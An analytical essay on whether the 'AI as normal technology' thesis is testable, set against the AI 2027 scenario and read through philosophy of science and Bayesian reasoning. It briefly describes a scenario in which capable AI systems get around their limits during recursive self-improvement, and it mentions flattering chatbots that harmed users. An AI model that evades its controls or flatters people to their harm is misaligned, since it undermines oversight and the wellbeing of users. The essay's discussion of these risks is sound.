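# Is the AI-as-normal-technology thesis unfalsifiable or a moving target?

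## What does the normal-technology view claim, and who disputes it?

The normal-technology view is that artificial intelligence (AI) will affect society much as electricity and the internet did, deeply but over decades and under human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Its main opponents are short-timeline forecasters, who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. The most prominent belong to the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* appeared twelve days before the essay. The two texts soon came to stand for the two sides of the debate. The columnist Ezra Klein used them this way, as the political scientist Henry Farrell notes in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*.

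The dispute is about method as well as speed. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome and decline to put probabilities on it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to their essay, reports that the project's forecasters could not get the pair to commit to a timeline. A view without a timeline may be unfalsifiable, meaning compatible with every possible observation. It may also be a moving target, meaning that its content changes as evidence arrives, so earlier failures no longer count against it.

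### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor write that the statement "AI is normal technology" is a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe present-day AI as a tool, and argue that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. They predict that this will remain so for the foreseeable future and that transformative economic and social effects will take decades. They also expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025, with a growing share of human work consisting of specifying what AI systems should do and keeping them under control. Their prescription is that people should treat AI as a tool they can and should control, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They recommend resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected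 developments, over attempts to restrict who may have the technology.

Anyone can check the description against AI as it is now, and the prediction against what happens later. The prescription is advice, which can be good or bad but not true or false. The prediction depends partly on that advice, because it assumes people will choose to keep control. Steve Newman, who summarised the essay in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* after its authors had reviewed a draft, thought the whole argument came down to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will resist the temptation to take humans out of the loop. If events did move fast because companies had handed over control, it would be hard to say whether the forecast had failed or people had ignored the advice.

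The word "normal" has misled some readers. Electricity counts as normal in this usage, so the word implies nothing about the size of the effects. It also doesn't imply that they are easy to foresee. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the authors point to AI companions and to the psychological harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users, both of which surprised most observers. They add that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the better title. They reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own logic fixes what it does to society.

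In a note to readers near the start of the essay, the authors say their goal is "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". They did not try to answer counterarguments one by one, since that would have made a long paper several times longer. In the guide, they describe a worldview as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, methods, predictions and possibly values, each of which supports the others. They conclude that a critic who takes a single sentence out of context and reads it with the other camp's assumptions will probably misread it. They also conclude that if the view is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong.

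Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what comes after the world of advanced AI that they describe. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about what an industrial society would look like but could not have predicted electricity or computers. For the period they do describe, they made some predictions that events could contradict, such as that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections.

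### From invention to institutional change

The guide restates the core of the thesis as a causal claim that a long chain of events separates a gain in capability (what an AI system can do under test) from an effect on society. The benefits and risks come when people put AI to use. The chain has four stages, adapted from diffusion-of-innovations theory, the study of how new ideas and tools spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk about the essay, gives an example of each stage and a reason it cannot go arbitrarily fast.

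| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, which raise capability | Large language models | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Developers turn the methods into products | An AI code editor | A capable system may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals start to use the products | People making simple apps with AI | Learning takes time, and safety calls for caution |
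| Adaptation | Organisations and institutions change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation of software | Firms reorganise slowly, and laws and norms change slowly |

The normal-technology view groups invention and innovation as development, and early adoption and adaptation as diffusion, the spread of real use through people, firms and institutions. It distinguishes diffusion from deployment, which means making a capability available in a product. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people may not use it. AI as Normal Technology reported in 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users turned to its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI had added them.

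"AI as Normal Technology" uses self-driving cars as its main example of how slow the chain can be, and contrasts them with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero surpassed every human player within hours, because each game took only computing time and a lost game harmed nobody. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which developers then used to improve the software again. That loop took more than two decades. Safety limited how much developers could expand the driving from one round to the next, and they couldn't skip a round, because many problems appear only on real streets. Newman cites cars from the robotaxi company Waymo that crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another incessantly.

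So the next round of invention depends on data from use in the world, and has to wait if that use spreads slowly. Narayanan expects the same in office work. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between Narayanan and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, discusses software agents that book travel. Narayanan accepts that an AI system can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers writing a rule for each, but he argues that much of that learning will have to take place in real organisations doing real tasks.

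The last stage can be slow even when the technology works well. Narayanan compares it to the electrification of factories, where owners had to reorganise production as well as change their power source. Some institutions barely change at all. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious. Better AI does not remove such obstacles, so the authors expect this stage to take decades and hold that their argument applies even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

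The car example may apply only partly to other work, because a driving error can kill someone, while an error in a draft email takes a minute to fix. "AI as Normal Technology" partly concedes this. It grants that language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation program, and it limits the strongest form of its claim to highly consequential tasks that developers cannot easily simulate. For the rest of the economy, it relies more on how people use AI. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Those figures come from an early stage of adoption and are equally consistent with slow adoption and the first years of fast adoption.

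### AI 2027 and the case for speed

*AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed scenario of how the next few years might go, written by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. In the scenario, AI companies use their own systems to automate AI research. The research speeds up and produces systems that are better at research, and capabilities climb quickly past the human level. Limits that hold for weaker systems then stop holding, because a sufficiently capable system can find ways around them. Lifland has since explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group chose a detailed story, though a vague one is more likely to be true, because detail gives people specific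 hypotheses to examine. The story's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began.

The scenario centres on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and the cycle repeats. The AI Futures Project expects this to begin within two to ten years of 2025. Its members do not expect a sudden jump, but they point out that exponential growth, though continuous, can still be dangerously fast.

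The loop leads to strong AGI (artificial general intelligence). Because people had used that term in many senses, the two camps agreed on a definition. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their joint statement in Asterisk, defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, work autonomously and coordinate with other AI systems at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. The AI 2027 camp thinks it more likely than not that companies will automate AI research and reach superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, within a decade. It accepts that AI will behave broadly like a normal technology until it comes close to strong AGI.

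Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They see general ability as a property of a system and its environment together, so developing it would require the same slow interaction with the real world that self-driving cars needed. They think recursive self-improvement would not remove that requirement, because a system cannot overcome an external bottleneck by improving its own design.

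The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have a reply to the self-driving example. They observe that a teenager can learn to drive within months while practising only now and then, and that some manage tolerably after no more than twenty hours of driving. The two-decade loop therefore reflects how inefficiently the AI of the time learned from data, and it gets shorter if systems learn more from each example. This is a serious reply, because it treats a supposed speed limit as something research could improve. It is weaker against limits that come later, since a car that learned to drive in an afternoon would still need a regulator's permission to carry passengers.

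The AI Futures Project makes a different argument about those limits. It says the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and the most cautious ones hardly matter. In its scenario, the important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies face little regulation and have strong reasons to use their own newest models. Cotra makes a related point in the conversation with Narayanan. She says AI may take a very long time to replace every last job, because the most conservative employers decide when that happens. But she is concerned with where explosive consequences could first occur, and one cautious hospital doesn't delay that. She thinks the effects on the wider world could stay small for years while companies apply AI almost entirely to AI research, and then become large within a short time. Narayanan answers that the impact outside the companies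 will be gradual, whatever happens inside them.

The camps disagree about the present as well as the future. The forecasters cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys measured different things, so both figures may be right, and each camp can find support for its own account of how doctors use AI.

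### Chronology of the exchange

- 3 April 2025: Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027*
- 15 April 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*
- About April 2025: Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*
- About August 2025: AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*
- September 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*
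- 12 November 2025: Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*
- 9 July 2026: Narayanan, *What will be left for us to work on?*, keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML)

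## What exactly do the short-timeline forecasters object to?

In their short written complaint, the forecasters object that the essay gives no date for transformative AI. The AI Futures Project says in the last part of its reply that it had wanted Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI arriving by a certain year.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a rough length, in decades, for the period that AI as Normal Technology describes. The missing date concerns what comes after it. In their guide to the essay, they say that parts of the framework may eventually need revision, but only further in the future than anyone can usefully anticipate. They do not say how far off that is.

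The AI Futures Project estimated the authors' timeline from their comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution and the later arrival of electricity. Industrialisation and electrification were roughly 50 to 100 years apart, depending on where one puts the start and peak of each, so the project took 50 to 100 years as the authors' likely position. It called this a guess and said it did not know whether they would accept 25 years, or 200.

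The comparison probably doesn't support the guess, because Narayanan and Kapoor used it to make a point about foresight, not duration. Still, it is one of the few clues to how long the framework is supposed to hold.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor justify avoiding numbers by arguing that a sound probability needs either a set of similar past events, as when an insurer prices car accidents, or a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, so they regard the forecasters' figures as personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Their argument concerns the probability of catastrophe, but the same problem would apply to a date for transformative AI.

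The AI Futures Project answers that the same standard would rule out numbers for risks that "AI as Normal Technology" takes seriously, such as nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about a person's yearly risk of dying in one. The project accepts that AI is harder to forecast but considers this a difference of degree. Its answer shows that wide disagreement is no reason to withhold an estimate, but not that anyone's estimate for AI is accurate. Stating a number does let other people check later how far off it was.

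### Why the date matters for policy

The complaint appears in a passage about whether to prepare for distant risks. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid climb in AI capability to far above the human level. They therefore see no need to plan beyond the world they describe, and they expect people to be better able to prepare for the next stage once that world exists. Whether this is good advice depends on when the next stage will come, and they give no date. Waiting does little harm if it is 200 years away, but could be a serious mistake if it is 25 years away and preparation takes 20.

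The AI Futures Project argues that early preparation makes sense even on a long timeline. It lists four problems that people now wish an earlier generation had dealt with: climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic resistance and the cost of housing in major cities. Remedies can also be slow, and a full return to nuclear power could take decades even with a concerted effort. The project concedes that distant risks are harder to foresee, and that the benefit of acting early shrinks as the chance of success falls. It still thinks some basic steps are worth taking against a severe danger that would arrive within our children's lifetimes.

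So the project's case for preparing does not depend on its own short timelines. Timelines matter more for deciding how much to give up to reduce the risk. Both camps support transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and AI incident reporting, and the project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies. They disagree when a measure against existential risk would slow the economy or make some other risk worse. The project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor would usually settle such conflicts by worrying less about existential risk. That choice is hard to judge without some idea of how soon the danger might arrive.

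The project also compares Narayanan and Kapoor's caution about speculative risks with the early debate over COVID-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers," who extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan, from "base-raters," who thought the very bad scenarios unlikely even if they could not say exactly why. The project argues that the base-raters mistook deep uncertainty for evidence of safety. It acknowledges that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, but answers that it is only asking people to act on their best guess. The comparison only partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor, because they do recommend preparing by building resilience, although they decline to plan around one particular catastrophe.

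### Who says "unfalsifiable" or "moving target"?

The terms "unfalsifiable" and "moving target" go further than what the leading forecasters have said. Neither appears in the AI Futures Project's reply, and Kokotajlo does not use them in Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), a debate with Narayanan that came out in June, about two months after the essay.

The other meetings between the camps were also mostly about speed. The newsletter writer dkalish summarised a debate between Lifland and Kapoor on 6 May 2025 in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, and recorded no charge that the normal-technology view is untestable. Lifland called Kapoor's prediction plausible, but thought it much more likely that recent rapid progress would continue. For example, Kapoor expected checking the output of AI systems to become a lasting part of human work, while Lifland expected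 AI systems to take it over after a brief transition.

Second Thoughts' *What I Saw Around The Curve* describes a session in which Kapoor and Kokotajlo discussed what they agree on, including that AI may advance rapidly in the short term. They discussed how fast AI will change society again on stage for the podcast Hard Fork (2026). If both camps can accept rapid near-term progress, that progress alone will not show which of them is right, so the request for later dates is more reasonable.

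Critics of the view have in fact made three separate complaints, which call for different replies.

**The view is too vague to be wrong.** This complaint is the closest to what the AI Futures Project wrote, but the project only asked for a date. It did not say that nothing could count against the view. It spent most of its reply arguing that particular claims in the essay are false, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, and to do that it had to give those claims a definite meaning. Other critics have also found definite claims to assess. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as testable and already failing.

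**The view is true by definition.** Narayanan and Kapoor count the tools people use, including AI, as part of human ability. In the Bankless debate, Narayanan said that if people keep control of AI and use it as a tool, gains in its capability effectively increase human intelligence. oliviahelens objects that this credits every improvement in AI to the humans who use it, so AI could never overtake them. The objection is sound when comparing AI with the people who use it, but a definition can't settle whether a person working with an AI system does better than the same system working alone. In chess, according to oliviahelens, the human partner stopped adding anything in about 2013. If that happened across most kinds of work, it would be odd to keep describing the results as human ability.

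The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, makes a similar point against both camps. Someone who believes that AI will do everything better than humans can conclude almost automatically that no jobs will remain, and someone who doesn't believe it can conclude almost automatically that some will. The argument for the first conclusion has three premises:

1. There is some number of jobs.
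2. If AI does a job better than a human, AI will end up doing that job.
3. AI can do everything better than a human.

If AI creates new jobs, the same reasoning applies to those, and so on until no work is left for people. According to theahura, the whole debate therefore depends on the third premise, about capability. But Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the second, because they expect the last stage of diffusion to be slow, and people can measure how long a better system goes unused in a job. They do call their thesis "almost tautological" to those who share it, but they mean its general account of how technology affects society.

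**The view changes as evidence arrives.** To show this, a critic would need an earlier and a later statement by Narayanan and Kapoor that differ in content. The critics quoted so far only suspect a problem with how they reason. oliviahelens compares them to people who said, after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, that chess had only ever needed brute force and that real intelligence would require Go or language. oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor move the goalposts in the same way when they argue that intelligence is too poorly defined to compare. The AI Futures Project has a similar suspicion about their claim that human forecasters are close to the limit of what is possible. It suggests that the same argument would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980 and at the best individual amateurs in 2010.

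Kokotajlo came closest to this complaint in a debate with Narayanan. Narayanan had said that society would already have "massively lost" if it put AI in charge of factories and gave it legal authority. Kokotajlo later understood him to be hopeful about keeping control even after companies had built large numbers of superintelligent systems. He said that this contradicted the earlier statement and that he was confused about Narayanan's position. Narayanan replied that he did not see the contradiction and that he expected careful oversight to make business sense. At most, this was an inconsistency within one conversation, not a change to the thesis after a failed prediction.

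### The argument over 2027, 2035 and 2045

Narayanan and Kapoor have replied directly to the complaint about vagueness. In the guide, they write that the *AI 2027* forecasters often ask them what the world will look like in 2027, and that they answer "pretty much like the world in 2025". The forecasters then ask about 2035 or 2045 and consider the lack of a concrete scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that such scenarios are meaningful only within the forecasters' worldview. They say they are concrete where they think they can be. They also hold that human, institutional and political choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*.

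The exchange was fuller in the Bankless debate, where Kokotajlo asked Narayanan to imagine being given an extra year of life to write a rival to *AI 2027*, and to say when his story would start to diverge from it. Narayanan gave the same answer about 2027 and said that any single scenario for the decades after 2027 would be one sample from a very broad range.

He did sketch the future of one industry, software. Over the next couple of decades, AI might become able to write large business programs with little human help. Hundreds of companies would then have little reason to buy the same program. Developers would instead make software for one company, one team or even one person, and a software engineer would spend most of the time talking to the client about what the program should do. Kokotajlo answered that he and his colleagues had faced the same uncertainty and had chosen one path for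 the sake of discussion, without being confident that events would follow it.

Kokotajlo then said that he, too, expected 2027 to look much like 2025. In his scenario, capabilities rise quickly inside the AI companies during 2027 while the economy stays basically the same, and the wider world begins to transform in 2028. The authors' answer about 2027 is definite, and events could contradict it, but it doesn't distinguish their view from his, so a forecaster has good reason to ask about a later year.

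The debate's host asked both men about 2030, and here their answers differed. Narayanan expected AI to change most jobs gradually, task by task, without replacing workers on a large scale by then. He thought disruption would come faster in education, art and people's relationships with AI companions. Kokotajlo thought the world would probably be "utterly radically transformed", with a network of automated mines, factories and data centres that could keep growing without human workers. He was not certain of this, and said his best guess for the main events had already moved from 2027 to about 2028.

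Narayanan's picture of 2030 is vague in places. He also said that a few jobs might undergo radical change and perhaps massive displacement, but not how much of this would amount to large-scale replacement. Still, his answer is incompatible with Kokotajlo's self-sustaining robot economy on any reading. He also named a clear failure. When Kokotajlo asked what would follow if very powerful AI arrived by the end of 2027, Narayanan said that "we're massively wrong on the timelines". When the AI Futures Project later published its complaint, it was right that no probability had been attached to a date, but Narayanan had already described an outcome that he would count as an error.

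The reply deals better with scenarios than with probabilities. Narayanan objects that a scenario picks one story out of many, but this doesn't apply to a probability, which summarises many possible stories at once. Against probabilities, he and Kapoor have their argument about foundations and another about definitions. They say in the guide that people may not be able to tell whether someone has built AGI even after the fact, in which case nobody could score a prediction about it. This second argument has been somewhat weaker since November 2025, when the two camps agreed on a definition of strong AGI in a joint statement published by Asterisk. In that statement, only the forecasters give a period for what they expect, while Narayanan and Kapoor give a pace, gradual growth from year to year.

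The authors do have evidence that detailed stories about society tend to fail. They consider the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's year-by-year forecast from 2021, remarkably accurate, but its predictions about social effects mostly wrong in direction. They report that Kokotajlo conceded the point about social effects in a discussion with one of them. This supports their refusal to describe daily life in 2045. It gives them less reason to avoid dates for capability, since they conclude from the same example that technical progress is easier to predict than social effects. In the debate, Kokotajlo had also asked whether superintelligence would arrive within a decade, which is a question about capability. Narayanan first disputed the concept. He later agreed when Kokotajlo suggested that he did not expect superintelligence that soon, and did not think it would transform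 the economy quickly even if it came.

The appeal to human choice is harder to assess. Kokotajlo compared a future population of AI systems to aliens who land on Earth, outperform the best humans at everything and double their numbers every six months. Narayanan replied that all of this was "a choice that we will not make", then added that we at least do not have to make it. If governments and companies did make that choice, the first statement would be a failed prediction, but the second would still be true because it means only that they could have chosen differently.

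Kokotajlo tries to forecast such choices. He expects AI companies to warn the US government that China will win unless it removes regulations, and he expects the government to agree. Narayanan forecasts choices too. He mentioned a Canadian ruling that made Air Canada pay a customer who had lost money because the airline's chatbot gave wrong information, and he predicted that the risk of similar claims would force companies to develop better controls before they use AI for anything serious. He also said he both predicted and hoped that in 2030 states would not have fully given in to an arms race. A reader can check that prediction in 2030, though it would be easier if he had said how much of an arms race would prove him wrong.

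## When is a broad view of the future untestable?

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that anyone who proposes a theory should state beforehand which observations would refute it. He made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, meaning that the theory must conflict with some observation people could in principle make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he took Einstein's theory of relativity as his model. The theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which seemed highly improbable in the physics of the time, and it would have failed if Arthur Eddington's 1919 observations had shown no bending.

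Popper described two ways a theory can escape refutation, and they match the two charges against the normal-technology view. He thought psychoanalysis was unfalsifiable because it could explain every possible human behaviour. Marxism, in his account, began with real predictions, but when these failed its defenders added assumptions to make it fit the facts, which made it a moving target.

Critics can easily call a view unfalsifiable too quickly. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued that Freud had named an observation that would refute his theory of anxiety neuroses, namely phobias in people whose sexual life was normal. Freud's account of paranoia as repressed homosexuality also implied that paranoia should become rarer where society grew more tolerant of same-sex relationships. Grünbaum considered psychoanalysis testable but badly supported. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor should likewise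 work out what the normal-technology view implies, including anything the two did not spell out, before calling it untestable.

Popper's test works best on universal laws, because a single exception refutes them. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a median outcome, which allows for faster and slower ones, so a sudden transformation would count against their view without strictly contradicting it.

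Popper's views on history give Narayanan and Kapoor some support for declining to describe 2045. He distinguished conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", from unconditional prophecies that Y will happen. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, while human society is neither. He also argued that no society can predict its own future discoveries, which will shape its history.

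A conditional claim about society can still be tested. One such claim in the normal-technology view is that if AI capability rises quickly, AI's effects on society will still arrive gradually. Popper distinguished laws from trends, which can end when the conditions behind them change, so he would have asked what this claim rests on. The slow spread of electricity is a trend, and it is evidence about AI only if the causes of that slowness still operate. The limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe at each stage of diffusion therefore matter more to their case than the historical comparison does.

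### Blaming another assumption

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a hypothesis in physics yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, such as those about how the instruments work. If a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge, and held that people could keep any belief if they changed enough of their other beliefs.

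The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses two planets to illustrate the problem. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit. Astronomers could not have known from logic alone that proposing an unknown planet would be right for Uranus and wrong for Mercury.

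Suppose AI took over most legal work within three years. The claim that technologies spread slowly would have ruled this out only when combined with further assumptions, such as that courts keep their rules about who may represent a client. A defender could keep the general thesis by saying that the courts had unexpectedly dropped those rules.

Every theory can be rescued from contrary evidence, so this is not a special fault of the normal-technology view. The philosopher Larry Laudan pointed out that a rescue can be logically possible without being reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a problem with this reply, which is that on Quine's account our standards for a reasonable rescue are also beliefs we could revise. But the two camps in the AI debate share ordinary standards of evidence, so Laudan's point is enough for judging between them.

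The Neptune rescue was reasonable partly because astronomers could use it to work out where to point a telescope. The excuse about courts could be equally useful. If lax rules explained the speed, legal work should have changed much more slowly in countries that kept strict rules. A defender who accepted that consequence would give critics a new way to refute the thesis.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the parts of their view to be right or wrong together, but their guide in AI as Normal Technology treats the arguments about the economy and about safety as largely separate. They write that a reader can coherently accept one set and reject the other. Observers can therefore judge the two sets separately. Fast automation of legal work would weaken the economic argument, but it would not show that people had lost control of AI.

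### When is it reasonable to protect a theory?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's standard too harsh, because it would have required astronomers to abandon Newton's theory over Mercury's orbit decades before they had a better one. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he proposed judging a whole research programme instead of a single theory. A programme has a hard core of central claims that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. In Newton's programme, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation, while the number of planets belonged to the belt.

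All programmes face facts that they cannot explain, so Lakatos looked at how their supporters respond. In a progressive programme, each new version predicts something unexpected, and some of these predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it returned on time. In a degenerating programme, supporters only explain things after the event. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose supporters predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society and later explained why it had happened in Russia instead.

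The hard core of the normal-technology view is its causal chain from capability to social effects. The guide in AI as Normal Technology says that no particular impact of AI belongs to this core. Estimates of how long each stage will take and which occupations will change first would then belong to the protective belt. By Lakatos's standard, Narayanan and Kapoor can revise those estimates and keep the core without making the thesis a moving target in any objectionable sense.

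They would still have to show that the changes lead to successful new predictions. If AI spread through accountancy much faster than they expected, for example, they might explain this by how standardised accounting work is. The explanation would be progressive if they also used it to predict which profession would change next, contrary to what others expected, and the prediction came true. If they used it only for accountancy and invented a different explanation for the next surprise, the programme would be degenerating.

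According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos treated scientific standing as a matter of degree, and a research programme that is doing badly can recover. He also thought supporters could honestly stay with a degenerating programme as long as they kept a public record of its failures. "Unfalsifiable" is therefore a poor label for a whole programme. Critics can instead say that it has produced no successful new predictions lately.

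Lakatos's standard works against any view that expects continuity. He gave a theory no credit for predicting what everyone already believes, so Newton's gets none for predicting that a dropped stone will fall. Narayanan and Kapoor call their claim very weak and say that many people already share it implicitly. Lakatos would therefore give them little credit for predicting that most hospitals will work in a familiar way in 2030, even though the short-timeline forecasters think this could well be false. A fairer standard would give some credit for correctly expecting that nothing dramatic would happen.

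### How much should an observation count?

Probability supplies such a standard. *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry, separates the claim that evidence cannot prove a theory from the claim that evidence cannot make it probable. Someone can accept the first claim and still let evidence change how strongly they believe something. The usual method is Bayes' rule, which for two competing views takes this form:

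odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other view is right. The observation is discriminating evidence when this ratio is far from 1.

An observer might start with even odds between the normal-technology view and the fast view, which is held by short-timeline forecasters. The probabilities below are for what happens by some agreed date. They are illustrative and come from neither camp.

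| Observation | Probability on the normal view | Probability on the fast view | Observer's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems reach near-maximum scores on current benchmarks | 0.8 | 0.9 | Fast view 53% |
| AI rapidly automates regulated professions | 0.05 | 0.4 | Fast view 89% |
| AI does not rapidly automate regulated professions | 0.95 | 0.6 | Normal view 61% |

The benchmark result does little to favor either view, because it was likely under both. Rapid automation of professions such as law and medicine would strongly favor the fast view, even though it had only a 40% chance under that view, because it was eight times as likely as under the normal view. It would raise the observer's belief in the fast view to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.05), or 89%. If the automation does not happen, the normal view gains less support, because that outcome was also more likely than not under the fast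 view.

By the same arithmetic, a vaguer forecast makes for a weaker test. Suppose supporters of the normal view had given rapid automation a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.05. If it then happened, the probability of the fast view would rise only to 57%. If it didn't, the probability of the normal view would rise only to 54%, compared with 61% under the 0.05 forecast. The supporters would have protected their view against a surprise but given up most of the credit for being right. Critics use "moving target" to describe supporters who first say 0.05 and change it to 0.3 after the automation has happened, because they get the protection without having accepted the smaller gain.

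Small amounts of evidence can add up. Five independent non-events, each as informative as the one in the table, would raise the probability of the normal view from 50% to about 91%. In practice, non-events would rarely be independent. If lawyers, doctors and accountants all hold back because AI systems make the same kind of error, their caution amounts to little more than one piece of evidence.

The example also assumes that one of the two views is correct. Duhem warned against this assumption in physics, where evidence against the particle theory of light did not establish the wave theory, because light might be something else. An observer who reaches 89% has learned that the fast view did much better than one rival, but a third account of AI might have done better than both.

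### Can people test a whole worldview?

In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan proposes a way to test rival worldviews without relying on a single event. He says that AI forecasters prefer questions with clear yes-or-no answers, which makes the questions very narrow. He would instead list indicators and predictions for each worldview, and people would then gather data and judge which worldview matched reality better. His example is the claim that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. He says this is too imprecise for a Metaculus question, "but that doesn't mean it isn't testable".

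He is right that a claim can be testable without fitting a yes-or-no question. Historians argue productively about whether the Industrial Revolution was sudden, even though no single statistic could settle it. Using several indicators also makes it harder to rescue a view by blaming an auxiliary assumption. One excuse may explain a surprise in law, but a defender who also needs separate excuses for medicine, accounting and banking will be much less convincing.

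People also need to interpret indicators, because what an indicator measures can change. Cotra discusses a proposal by Steve Newman to track the share of live software problems on the code-sharing site GitHub that AI solves without human help. As AI learns to solve one kind of problem, people will use it for all problems of that kind, so the remaining problems will be the ones it can't solve. The measured share could therefore stay low even if programming changed completely.

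But the people who interpret the indicators may share one side's assumptions. This is a serious problem under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of a worldview, which includes ways of interpreting evidence. The guide in AI as Normal Technology says each camp seems to grow more certain of its interpretation as more evidence about AI adoption comes out.

The guide contains an example of how this might happen. OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their work. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that developers are reluctantly accepting how much work adoption requires, but a short-timeline forecaster could conclude that developers have found a way to speed adoption up. A judge from either camp could, in good faith, become more confident in their own view from the same news.

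Popper faced a similar problem, because he thought scientists have to agree to accept an observation before it can refute anything. He compared them to jurors, who reach a verdict under rules that exist before the trial. A court can later overturn that verdict. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper wanted agreement to settle only particular statements of fact, never the general theory.

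For AI, this would mean asking a panel whether software issued a tenth of a country's prescriptions without a doctor's approval in 2029, rather than whether AI is a normal technology. Each camp would say beforehand how much a yes would surprise it. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that science is more objective when its participants bring different values and assumptions to it, which suggests that the panel should include people from both camps and people from neither.

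Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to numerical probabilities need not prevent this. They could rank possible observations by how much each would surprise them, and Narayanan has already told Cotra that certain results would change his mind. A ranking gives less information than probabilities, but it would stop either side from deciding afterwards that it had expected everything.

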